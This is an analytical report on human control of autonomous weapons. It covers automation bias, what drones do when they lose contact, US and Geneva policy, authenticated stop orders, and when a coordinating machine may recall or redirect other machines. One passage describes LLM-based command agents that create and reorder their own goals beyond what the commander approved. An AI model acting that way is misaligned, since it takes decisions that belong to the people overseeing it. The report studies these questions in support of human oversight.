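A common answer is to have people command groups instead of single machines. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, reports that workload can then stay constant as the swarm grows. This makes steering easier, but if every drone may attack something, people still have just as many targets to judge. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that a commander state the aim and the acceptable risk, then trust the machines to work out the details, as good officers do with their subordinates. But that trust depends on competence and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues conclude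 that machines meet several of the principles behind this style of command only in some contexts.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

An operator with only a few seconds has no time to form an independent view, and the quickest check is to ask whether anything obvious contradicts the answer already on the screen. Faster software doesn't necessarily make this worse. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that helps to identify targets. With it, twenty people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target, or to approve more targets, in which case the time for each human check would stay the same.

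Reliable machines also deprive people of practice at catching errors. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), another survey, reports that performance suffers when people have too little to do as well as when they have too much. An air-defence crew can face both in one shift, with hours of empty screens followed by a minute of intense activity.

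When something goes wrong, the operator is the easiest person to blame. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that operators are likely to be blamed wherever an organisation has not settled who is responsible for what. Scholars call such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the rest. The operator is formally responsible but may have no practical way to interrupt the machine.

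Fear of blame may also discourage people from using a veto they do have. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. A sailor could therefore expect more blame for stopping an automatic gun just before a missile hits the ship than for letting the gun keep firing with equally harmful results.

### What helps, and by how much

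The West Point results are the best evidence for training, but the researchers compared two groups of people, not the same people before and after a course. Short courses may even make crews trust AI more than before, since Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that reliance on AI peaks among people with moderate knowledge. Crews probably need practice at catching the errors of the particular weapon they will use.

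Telling cadets how far to trust a machine affected their decisions. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to matched members of the public, who changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of the time. Unlike this fixed description, a useful display of uncertainty would have to change with each target, because a computer's confidence may vary between them. Kahn and colleagues add that the best designs make people verify the machine's answer for themselves, and that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust.

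Reducing the number of machines per operator should help too, although Hunt and colleagues' results suggest that a small cut may not bring relief right away. Preparing plans in advance also reduces workload. In the OFFSET exercise, the commander's workload rose while he or she adjusted a play and fell once the play went out, but launching a ready-made plan barely changed it. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system that adapts to how busy a person is. The system lowered the estimated workload of overloaded participants on every measure except physical effort. However, a lower workload doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more mistakes. If such a system helps by taking over decisions, it will reduce human control just as an emergency begins.

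The evidence for slower default modes comes more from experience than from experiments. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 protected friendly aircraft only until one mistaken order took them off standby. Crews also need different defaults for slow drones and fast missiles.

### People fail without machines too

Defenders of automation can reply that these studies compare human supervision with perfection, when the alternative may be a frightened person with no help. The Vincennes case supports this reply in part, because the ship's Aegis system had a civilian airliner's altitude right when the crew had it wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the case but go too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer, because Aegis could not recognise an airliner.

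The experiments also support the reply. Members of the public did little better than chance at identifying aircraft even without a time limit, so good advice could have helped many of them. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly during practice, correct use of the algorithm's advice rose with their knowledge of AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

This is a good argument against switching the computer off, but a weaker argument for removing the person, because the Tornado's crew died when a computer was wrong and nobody overruled it. A human check adds safety only if the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes.

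### Is the veto real?

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, write that a person in the loop must be able to understand the system, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome. In an emergency, this means an operator needs five things before a veto can count as a safeguard.

| The operator needs | Question to ask | Example of what can go wrong |
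|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the operator see evidence that the machine is wrong, apart from the machine's own verdict? | The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude |
| Time | Once the machine's choice is visible, can the operator check it and still stop the attack? | A fast missile may leave six seconds |
| Competence | Has the operator recently caught errors like this in realistic drills? | Patriot crews were still repeating old mistakes in later tests |
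| A working stop command | Will the order reach the weapon and take effect before impact? | A missile may choose its target after launch, when nobody can overrule it |
| Freedom to use it | Could the operator stop an attack, turn out to be wrong and not suffer for it? | The Army had taught Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system |

The operator needs all five conditions at once. If each were met nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would be met only 59 per cent of the time. Even a skilled operator can't stop the weapon if the radio link is dead or if they learn of the target only after it has been hit.

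A navy or army can test how well a crew supervises a weapon by adding false targets to an exercise that runs at the speed of a real attack, preferably after several quiet hours and without warning the crew. It should count how many wrong shots the crew stopped in time and how many correct ones it stopped by mistake, because a crew that vetoed every shot would otherwise get a perfect score. If the crew does badly, the commander can slow the weapon down or give each operator fewer machines. If neither is possible, the commander should stop counting the operator as a safeguard and, before anyone switches the weapon on, set tighter limits on what it may attack.

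## What should an armed machine do when it loses contact with its operators?

An order to stop an attack only helps if it reaches the weapon. The crew of the Vincennes was on the same ship as its missiles, but a drone's operator may be many kilometres away and connected to it only by radio. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine will do if it loses the signal. An enemy who learns what it will do can trigger that response by jamming the signal.

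### How a machine detects a lost link

A control link carries orders to the machine and returns video and status reports, and either direction can fail alone. A jammer masks a radio signal with noise and works best on receivers close to it. A jammer near the target may therefore block orders to a drone while the video still gets through, so the operator can see the attack but can no longer stop it. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth also block radio. Contact can also be lost when equipment breaks or a shell kills the operator.

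Satellite navigation can fail separately. A drone that has lost it may still receive orders but can't work out where it is.

Machines often detect a lost link by listening for a "heartbeat", a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. The machine times the gap since the last valid message and treats the link as lost when the gap gets too long. Suppose the station sends one message a second and the limit is three missed in a row. If one message in twenty goes missing at random, a false alarm occurs about every two hours and twenty minutes on average. If jamming blocks half the messages, the machine treats the link as lost after about 14 seconds on average. Raising the limit to ten missed messages would increase that time to about 34 minutes, but after a complete loss a drone flying at 30 metres per second would cover 300 metres before it reacted.

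Under partial jamming, the link may repeatedly drop and return. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes that a machine should lose permissions at once when its information gets worse and regain them only slowly. Otherwise, a single message that got through the jamming could cause a weapon to resume its attack.

A timer can detect that messages have stopped, but not why. A hill, a jammer, a flat battery or the operator's death can all cause the same silence, so any default that treats silence as proof of an enemy attack will sometimes be wrong.

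### Seven possible defaults

A machine's fail-safe state is the behaviour meant to limit harm when something goes wrong. Which behaviour limits harm depends on where the machine is and whom it was protecting.

| Default after a lost link | Who is in danger | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | People the weapon was defending | A gap in the defence while the jamming lasts |
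| Return | People at the base, if the weapon is still armed or damaged | An end to the attack, and perhaps a route to the base |
| Loiter | People below, if the fuel runs out | Time to escape, and a predictable target to shoot at |
| Land | Anyone who finds the weapon | A chance to capture it and study its software |
| Disarm or self-destruct | People under the falling wreckage | The loss of a weapon for the price of some radio noise |
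| Finish an approved attack | Anyone who has come near the target since the approval | Little protection, though the operator can no longer correct a mistake |
| Seek new targets | Anyone who resembles a target, including civilians and friendly troops | Little protection, but a chance to lure the weapon to decoys |

A drone that holds fire after losing contact still has to go somewhere, so designers can combine several defaults. It might hold fire immediately, circle for two minutes in case the link comes back, then fly home, landing early if its battery runs low. A police robot on the ground can simply stop where it is, but if it is carrying an explosive, officers may have to approach it.

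Holding fire is also a poor default for some defensive weapons. If a remotely supervised gun is protecting a base from missiles, an enemy could jam its link just before attacking and the gun would do nothing. A rule meant to protect people elsewhere would then endanger the people on the base. This risk is a reason to add a cable or a second radio, or to keep an operator beside the gun, before considering letting it fire unsupervised.

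A machine that is programmed to return home when it loses contact must be able to navigate there. In 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170, an unarmed surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false navigation signals, so that its autopilot landed it in Iran instead of at its home base. American officials disputed this and blamed a malfunction. Whoever was right, a return procedure that relies only on satellite signals gives an enemy something to attack besides the control link.

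Disarming a weapon makes its fuse safe but leaves an explosive that someone could find and reuse. Self-destruction, which some treaty proposals would require in certain weapons, avoids this but is dangerous over a town. A machine can self-destruct over an empty field instead only if it can still determine its location.

The first five defaults give an enemy some reason to jam the machine's communications. The last two remove most of that reason but shift more of the risk to bystanders. Those two differ in whether a person chose the target.

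### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense used to have an explicit rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. Its 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to make sure that, if communications failed or got worse, the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text and does not include its sentence on lost communications. People who still cite that rule as current policy are citing a superseded document.

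Much of the rule still applies indirectly. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is still intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to seek new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new text clearly requires senior review for a weapon with such a mode, with certain exceptions. So the department hasn't permitted semi-autonomous weapons to choose their own targets when they lose contact, but it no longer states the prohibition in a sentence that an engineer could turn directly into a test.

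A broader requirement now covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must complete an attack within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator, and if it has lost contact, it can only end the attack. This applies only when the weapon can't stay within its limits, so an autonomous weapon that loses contact ten minutes into an approved one-hour search could, on this wording, continue for the other fifty.

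Scharre reads the limits as ruling out weapons with no bounds on time or area. He also notes that the tests for these requirements must now "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as intended, whereas the department previously had to "ensure" it.

The definitions seem to require more of operator-supervised weapons. Operators must be able to stop these weapons even after a failure, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that a supervised weapon needs a backup link, or a default that stops it when the main link fails. The department doesn't spell this out, but it should, because the 2023 version also made the problem more likely. Under the old text, a supervised gun defending a base could skip the senior review only if it was in the same place as people, who could shut it down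 by hand. Scharre explains that the new text drops this condition, so the nearest person able to shut the gun down by hand may be far away.

The 2023 wording may not last. The White House ordered an update due by the end of September, and its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be a simple improvement.

### Why jamming in Ukraine changed drone guidance

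Much of the fighting in Ukraine has involved FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers by watching live video. The link tends to fail in the drone's final dive, because hills and trees come between it and the pilot and it gets closer to any jammer mounted on the target. A pilot may lose control in the last few hundred metres of a ten-kilometre flight.

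Watling and Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilots' skill and the part of the front. Jamming was only one of the causes.

Terminal guidance covers the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone stores that part of the picture, then looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers towards it. Jamming the radio doesn't interrupt this process because it runs on board. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone made by AeroVironment, could also pursue a selected target after losing their data link, although Just Security reports that operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

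Kateryna Bondar, of CSIS, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs one or two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. An army short of drones and trained pilots would want such guidance even if it had no interest in autonomous weapons as such.

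Those figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may have used the new guidance in conditions that suited it. They also count only hits on targets, not mistakes. A tracker can lose its target in smoke, shadow or trees, or switch to a similar vehicle parked beside it. The drone then attacks something that nobody selected.

Both sides have also countered jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio noise doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot keeps the video and can turn the drone away at any point before impact. But the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it suits a short attack near the front better than a raid on a distant airfield.

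Militaries may also want machines that do more than finish an attack. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia began using the V2U in February 2025. This attack drone can operate without a radio link and, according to Just Security, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This account comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't include how often the drone chooses the right target. American planners have a similar motive because they are preparing to fight without reliable communications in a possible Indo-Pacific war, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

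### Finishing an attack or choosing a new target

Suppose a pilot marks a tank from 300 metres away and the link fails as the drone begins its dive at 30 metres per second. The drone arrives ten seconds later. In that time, a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves about 80 metres and probably stays in the camera's view. The software only has to keep following the tank the pilot chose.

If a brigade's drones arrive twenty minutes after scouts spot a tank formation, a tank travelling at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Software that finds a tank in that area has to determine whether it belongs to the original formation, because a semi-autonomous weapon is not allowed to attack a tank merely for being the same model.

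Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields, falls between these examples. According to Just Security, the drones could use onboard cameras to identify and prioritise targets within groups their operators had selected, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Parked bombers also stay in place in the minutes after an operator selects them, so the approval stayed accurate for longer.

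A drone that finishes an attack after losing its link can still kill the wrong people. A child may run towards the tank, or the tank's crew may climb out to surrender, and the pilot can no longer turn the drone away. Defenders of terminal guidance answer that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. That comparison is fair for a ten-second dive, but it gets weaker as the flight gets longer, because a drone may spend half an hour searching for a target and a shell does not.

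A sensible rule would let a weapon that has lost its link continue only against an object it was already tracking when a person approved the attack, and only for a short time. If the tracker loses that object, the weapon should break off rather than look for another target. An enemy could exploit this rule by using smoke, and some attacks would fail. That seems acceptable, because otherwise a tracking fault could determine what the weapon attacks next.

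### American bombers and the Soviet Perimeter system

Cold War planners faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet arrangements assigned almost opposite meanings to silence.

In the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure that it first called "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". If radar showed a possible attack, bombers could take off and fly towards their targets before anyone knew whether the warning was real. At a set point, each crew had to turn back unless it had received and verified a coded order to continue, so a crew whose radio had failed would return home.

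This let commanders get the aircraft off the ground without committing them to war. It also gave the Soviet Union a reason to jam the order, since a bomber that received no order would not attack. The United States could tolerate that weakness because it had several ways of sending the order and, later, missiles that didn't depend on it. Another weakness was that a Soviet radar operator watching the bombers approach had no way of knowing that they would turn round. In April 1958 the Soviet government complained to the United Nations Security Council about nuclear-armed bombers flying towards its borders.

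Soviet planners instead feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. In response, the Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. It is best known for its command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Many people know Perimeter as the "Dead Hand", a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. The journalist David Hoffman gives a different account in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Soviet documents and on people who had worked on nuclear command. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it. In the system they built, duty officers in a deep bunker would launch the command rockets if three conditions held:

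- the leadership had activated the system in advance, during a crisis
- the officers had lost contact with the leadership
- sensors showed that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory

So loss of contact alone wasn't enough to fire anything, and people had to take the last documented step. Loss of contact did remove the need to ask anyone more senior.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait instead of launching at once, because retaliation would still be possible. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the officers in the bunker being able and willing to stop a mistaken launch. They might have had more time than a Patriot crew, but little independent information beyond the sensors and a dead telephone line, and a standing expectation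 that they would launch. It is unclear from the public record whether they would have refused.

The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but Russia has not published how much of the decision people now make.

Positive control is the better model for an armed drone. Losing one attack to a jammer rarely harms a country as much as losing its ability to retaliate, the fear that made Perimeter seem reasonable. Drones also lose contact far more often than national leaders do.

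### Why a stop order needs a password

A weapon has to check who sent an order to stop. Anyone with a transmitter can send one, and if the weapon obeyed them all, an enemy could switch off an air defence battery or send a whole drone force home.

In a typical scheme for authenticating orders, the control station and the weapon share a secret key. The station uses the key, the order and a serial number to calculate a short code, then sends the order, the number and the code. The weapon repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. It also rejects any serial number it has already accepted, which prevents an enemy from recording a genuine recall order and replaying it later.

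The code also has to be long enough. An enemy trying a thousand random 32-bit codes a second would need about 25 days on average to find the right one. A 64-bit code would take nearly 300 million years. Stealing the key is much easier than guessing it, especially from a drone that has landed intact behind enemy lines. Each drone should therefore have its own key, so that one capture doesn't expose the rest. The Department of Defense requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm an intruder could cause.

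Strict checks can make a weapon reject a genuine stop order because of a damaged message or an outdated key. For an attack drone, obeying a false stop order usually wastes a mission, while ignoring a real one may kill people, so designers should make stopping easier than attacking. One officer's code might be enough to recall the drone even if launching an attack takes two. The balance is different for a ship's missile defence gun, because obeying a false stop order could kill everyone on board.

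Authentication lets a weapon reject forged orders, but it doesn't stop an enemy from jamming real ones. If people are to be able to recall a machine at any time, it must keep a receiver open for its whole mission, whether the order comes from a person or another machine, and an enemy can attack that channel. If the machine also has to confirm each order, its transmissions may reveal its location. Closing the channel removes these weaknesses but also makes recall impossible.

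The remaining choice is whether a jammed weapon should continue its attack or stop. If it continues until someone stops it, operators can't correct its mistakes while it is jammed. The alternative is to let its permission expire unless someone renews it, as with the bombers, so that jamming ends the attack. A commander can set how long each permission lasts. With a ten-minute permission, a drone flying at 30 metres per second can travel 18 kilometres after its last contact. With an hour, it can travel 108 kilometres, and an enemy has to jam it for longer to stop it. But nobody can call it back from the wrong target during that hour.

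## May a machine that commands other machines recall or redirect them?

A drone that can't reach its operators may still be in radio contact with other drones, or with a computer in a vehicle a few kilometres away. That computer could order the drone to break off an attack when no person can, but it could also order the drone to attack something else.

A coordinating machine is a computer or vehicle that assigns tasks to other uncrewed units. A recall ends or suspends a unit's mission and sends it to a safe place or puts it in a safe state, such as holding fire. A redirect gives the unit a new position, task or target. No major legal or policy framework expressly regulates recalls that one machine orders and another carries out, so lawyers and commanders must infer an answer from rules written for other purposes. The most defensible answer is that a machine may stop an attack by itself but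 needs a person's authority to start one or redirect it to a new target.

"Command" only loosely describes what such a machine does. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and expects the commander to make decisions and lead. A computer can make some of the decisions, and an officer can delegate some authority to it, but nobody can court-martial it, so a person still has to answer for its orders.

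### Three ways to organise a group of machines

With a central coordinator, one computer collects data on every unit's position, fuel and weapons, assigns each unit a task and sends the orders. When a unit drops out, the computer repeats the calculation without it. Twelve drones can be paired with twelve tasks in 479,001,600 ways, but mathematicians worked out in the 1950s how to find the best one without trying them all.

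An operator who wants to stop a group of machines commanded by a coordinating machine has to reach only the coordinator. But if an enemy destroys the coordinator, the other machines stop receiving instructions, and if an enemy captures it, they may receive hostile ones.

In a group with a leader and followers, one vehicle, sometimes with a pilot on board, makes the plan. The others keep their positions relative to it and take tasks from it. If a follower crashes, the leader gives its task to another. If the leader crashes, the next machine on a list takes over. If a hill blocks the leader's signal for a few seconds, a follower may take over while the leader is still flying, and the group then gets two sets of orders.

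Longo uses the term "drone swarm" only for groups with decentralised coordination, in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules. Such drones can divide tasks by auction. Each drone calculates the resources it would need for a task and broadcasts that figure as a bid, and the lowest bidder takes the task. If the winner's messages stop, the others hold another auction.

Suppose drone A is two minutes from a bridge and three from a crossroads, while drone B is four minutes from the bridge and nine from the crossroads. If they auction the bridge first, A wins it and B has to fly to the crossroads, which takes 11 minutes of flying between them. A central coordinator that compared all four figures would send A to the crossroads and B to the bridge, which takes seven. Militaries may accept the worse plan because an auction can continue after the loss of any one drone.

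Recalling a group with no commanding machine is harder, because no single machine can pass the order to all the others directly. If twelve drones relay it along a chain and each relay takes half a second, the last drone receives it after 5.5 seconds. When three drones turn back, the rest may also register three unfilled tasks and bid for them, so the attack goes ahead with different drones. To prevent this, a recall has to suspend the task as well as the drone.

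All three arrangements exist mainly to reassign tasks. Banning every redirect ordered by a machine would effectively ban machines from coordinating other machines, including those that search for survivors.

### Golden Horde

The US Air Force tested a version of this in its Golden Horde programme, in which bombs shared data in flight and chose from a "playbook" of cooperative behaviours, such as two bombs striking one target at the same time. A mission planner had already set the conditions for each play and ranked the targets.

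In December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs over a test range. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the programme, the bombs exchanged data by radio and detected a GPS jammer. The planner's rules ranked other targets above the jammer, so the bombs selected the two with the highest priority. But an error in loading the software kept the new coordinates from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs hit a preplanned fail-safe location.

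The laboratory reported success with four bombs in February 2021 and with six in May. In the May test, a ground station sent a new target to bombs already in the air, and they changed course. The Air Force then moved most of the work into simulation.

Three drops on a test range show that software can reassign weapons within limits set by people, but they can't establish how often such weapons would pick the wrong target in a war. The failed test is perhaps the most useful, because a redirect broke down halfway and the bombs still had an approved location to go to. Without that location, a software error would have determined where they landed.

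### Drone wingmen, swarms and AI agents

Drone wingmen are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed aircraft. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, shot down a target drone with a missile. A crewed fighter supplied the tracking data. The Ghost Bat could adjust its own position, but an operator aboard a radar plane authorised the shot.

Ukrainian units have gone further in combat with software from the company Swarmer. An officer told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. People choose the target area and give the go-ahead, then the drones decide among themselves when each one strikes and adapt if one runs low on battery. The Journal's article doesn't include an error rate.

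People still do most of the coordination in Ukraine. The country's battlefield software, Delta, has to integrate about 400 types of drone, yet a strike by a single FPV drone typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The paper predicts that software will take over more of that work, including choosing targets.

The newest systems proposed for commanding other machines are AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how a commander would state a goal in ordinary language and the agent would break it into smaller goals, assign sensors or vehicles to them, check the results and repeat the cycle until it had met the goal. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that could direct autonomous vehicles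 from plain-language orders. The Pentagon also says it is building a network of AI agents for commanders while keeping human judgement at the centre of targeting, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Davidovic, an ethicist, finds it unclear how far such uses have got in practice, so there is no test record to compare with Golden Horde's. She objects in principle. Older software follows goals programmers wrote, whereas an agent interprets what the commander meant. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might create its own goals for surveillance and interception, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. The commander approved only the original instruction, so nobody has approved the new priorities. She concludes that some of these agents, particularly those that combine data and manage battles where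 people may die, are incompatible with human judgement and control.

She groups an agent's ability to halt itself with its ability to assign tasks to other machines. Both involve initiative, but her argument is much stronger against assigning tasks. An agent that misreads an order and sends a drone to the wrong village has made a decision that belonged to a person, while stopping because of the same mistake usually returns the decision to that person.

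### Five orders a coordinating machine might give

An order to recall or redirect a machine should be judged by whether it reduces force, leaves it unchanged or creates a new decision to attack, because the order's name is a poor guide to its effect.

| Order | Effect on force | May a machine give it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Reduces it | Yes, unless the unit is protecting someone |
| Recall | Reduces it at the target but moves an armed machine elsewhere | Yes, to a place and along a route that people have approved |
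| Reposition | Usually leaves it unchanged | Yes, within the approved area |
| Change target | Creates a new decision to attack, unless a person has already approved the new target | Only within that approval |
| Open fire | Starts it | No, though a person may approve missile defence in advance |

Repositioning an unarmed drone is traffic control, but repositioning a weapon that attacks whatever it finds can give it new targets. If a drone searches a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres and a coordinator moves that circle 30 kilometres east, the old and new areas do not overlap. Every object the drone may now attack is outside the commander's approval, even though the coordinator gave no instruction about targets.

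An order to change the target is the hardest to classify. The American directive distinguishes between a particular formation and any tank of a given model, and the chair of the Geneva talks drew much the same distinction in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" has to be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves.

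This suggests that a coordinating machine that moves a drone from the third tank to the fifth, in a formation an officer picked out, is only dividing up an approved attack. If it sends the drone to look for tanks in the next valley, it is selecting a new target. This is an inference, because the chair was explaining which weapons count as autonomous, not what one machine may order another to do.

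An officer may need to reconsider an attack even on a listed target. If a listed tank has parked beside a clinic since the officer approved the attack, the facts behind that approval have changed. Sending more drones could also change the officer's decision, so approval to send two against a tank near some houses does not cover sending eight.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people to keep checking an attack after it has begun. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

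The United States and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers every state bound by a similar customary duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. Türkiye stated for the record in September that its obligations depend on the law that applies to it as a state outside the treaty.

A machine can't owe this duty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts that ran the Geneva talks, records negotiators' provisional agreement that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But a machine can help people meet the duty by detecting a change near the target, warning an operator or stopping the attack until somebody has looked.

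Machines are better at recognising a bus than at deciding whether the likely harm to its passengers would be excessive. Engineers can test recognition with thousands of pictures, but judging the harm means weighing it against the value of the target, which depends on the commander's plans and on a moral judgement. The treaty uses both "suspend" and "cancel", which suggests a sensible division of labour. A machine can suspend an attack on a simple sign that something has changed, and a person can then decide whether to cancel it.

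The word "apparent" in Article 57 is unclear when a coordinator's camera detects a bus but no person sees the picture in time. A literal reader could say the bus has not become apparent, because the people who owe the duty did not know about it. That reading would favour an army that kept its officers uninformed. It also fits badly with the rest of Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible steps to verify targets. A commander whose software could recognise a bus, but who gave it no way to interrupt the attack, would have difficulty claiming to have taken every feasible precaution. Courts have not settled the point, and this argument goes beyond the treaty's words.

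### A rule that treats stopping and starting differently

It makes sense to let a coordinating machine order a unit to hold fire or recall it to an approved safe state without human approval, but to require a person's authority before it starts an attack or redirects a unit to a target outside the existing approval. Emergency stops in factories work similarly. Anyone can press the button, but releasing it does not restart the machine, which someone has to check and restart deliberately.

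The main reason is that commanders can usually relaunch an attack that a machine stopped by mistake, but nobody can undo one that it started by mistake. Speed also matters, because an order to stop loses its value within seconds, while a decision to attack can more often wait for a person.

The rule has to treat resuming an attack as starting one. A machine that could both hold fire and lift the hold would control when every shot was fired, even though its only formal power was to stop. A machine can also steer an attack by stopping only part of it. Suppose a commander approves strikes on a bridge and a depot because destroying both would trap an enemy unit. If the coordinator recalls only the drones heading for the bridge, the depot strike continues without the military advantage that justified it. The coordinator should therefore report each stop immediately and identify any other part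 of the attack that depended on the part it stopped.

No framework states this rule, but several existing provisions point towards it. In their December 2025 draft, the Geneva negotiators asked states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can deactivate itself, and that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Together, these measures would let a machine switch itself off but not rewrite its mission. Under the American directive, a weapon that can't stay within its limits is already expected to end its attack or ask an operator. It is an inference that a second machine may order the stop.

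The Geneva wording is also awkward in two ways. First, a recall ends a mission, which is arguably the most significant modification possible, so a strict reader might conclude that the wording forbids the safest order on the list. Second, the wording covers changes made "by the system". The draft describes a weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other components, so a coordinator and its drones seem to count as one system. A government that bought the coordinator separately could argue that the coordinator was a different system and that the drones had not modified anything themselves.

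States have since replaced that draft with the report they adopted in September 2026. By then the chair preferred "material" to words such as "substantially", which the chair considered ambiguous, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Türkiye declared that it reads paragraph 36D of the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. If that reading is correct, a commander can make recalls permissible by writing them into the mission plan. It would also permit almost any redirect under a broad enough plan, such as one that authorises attacks on all missile launchers in a province.

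CSIS proposes to close the gap between separate systems by counting software that directs weapons as an autonomous weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This seems right for a coordinator that chooses targets. A coordinator that can only stop other machines does not select or engage targets, so it would fall outside the definition and avoid the reviews that come with it. CSIS also suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This broader test could arguably include a coordinator that recalls machines protecting soldiers.

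Binding rules are unlikely to settle these questions soon. In November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### When a recall does harm

The asymmetric rule depends on stopping being the safer mistake, which is often untrue when a machine is protecting somebody. If a coordinator detects an unknown aircraft nearby and recalls the interceptor drones guarding a field hospital, the next attack drone reaches the hospital.

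As with a lost link, the safe state has to suit the mission. For the interceptors, it might be to stay over the hospital and engage only incoming munitions. The commander can also list units that the coordinator may not recall. This weakens the rule, but the commander must then decide openly, before launch, whose safety comes first.

A coordinator may also recall drones by mistake. Suppose it checks the picture from each of twelve drones once a second during a ten-minute attack, which makes 7,200 checks. If it mistakes something for a civilian vehicle once in 10,000 checks, the chance of at least one false recall is slightly above 50%. Requiring two detections in a row would delay a recall by one second and, if the errors were independent, cut that chance to about one in 14,000. But the errors usually aren't independent, because a shadow that looks like a bus in one picture still looks like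 a bus a second later.

An enemy might also provoke recalls on purpose by parking buses beside its missile launchers. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but a coordinator can't prevent it. A person can reverse the recall after looking at the evidence. That power is essential, but an operator who has reversed ten false recalls may reverse the eleventh without looking at the evidence.

The route home can also be dangerous. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was flying back to base. A coordinator that sends twelve armed drones back over a town, or through airspace where friendly guns are in automatic mode, may only shift the danger elsewhere. Planners need to approve routes and holding areas before launch and tell the air defence crews about them. If no approved route or holding area is available, circling away from people may be better than returning.

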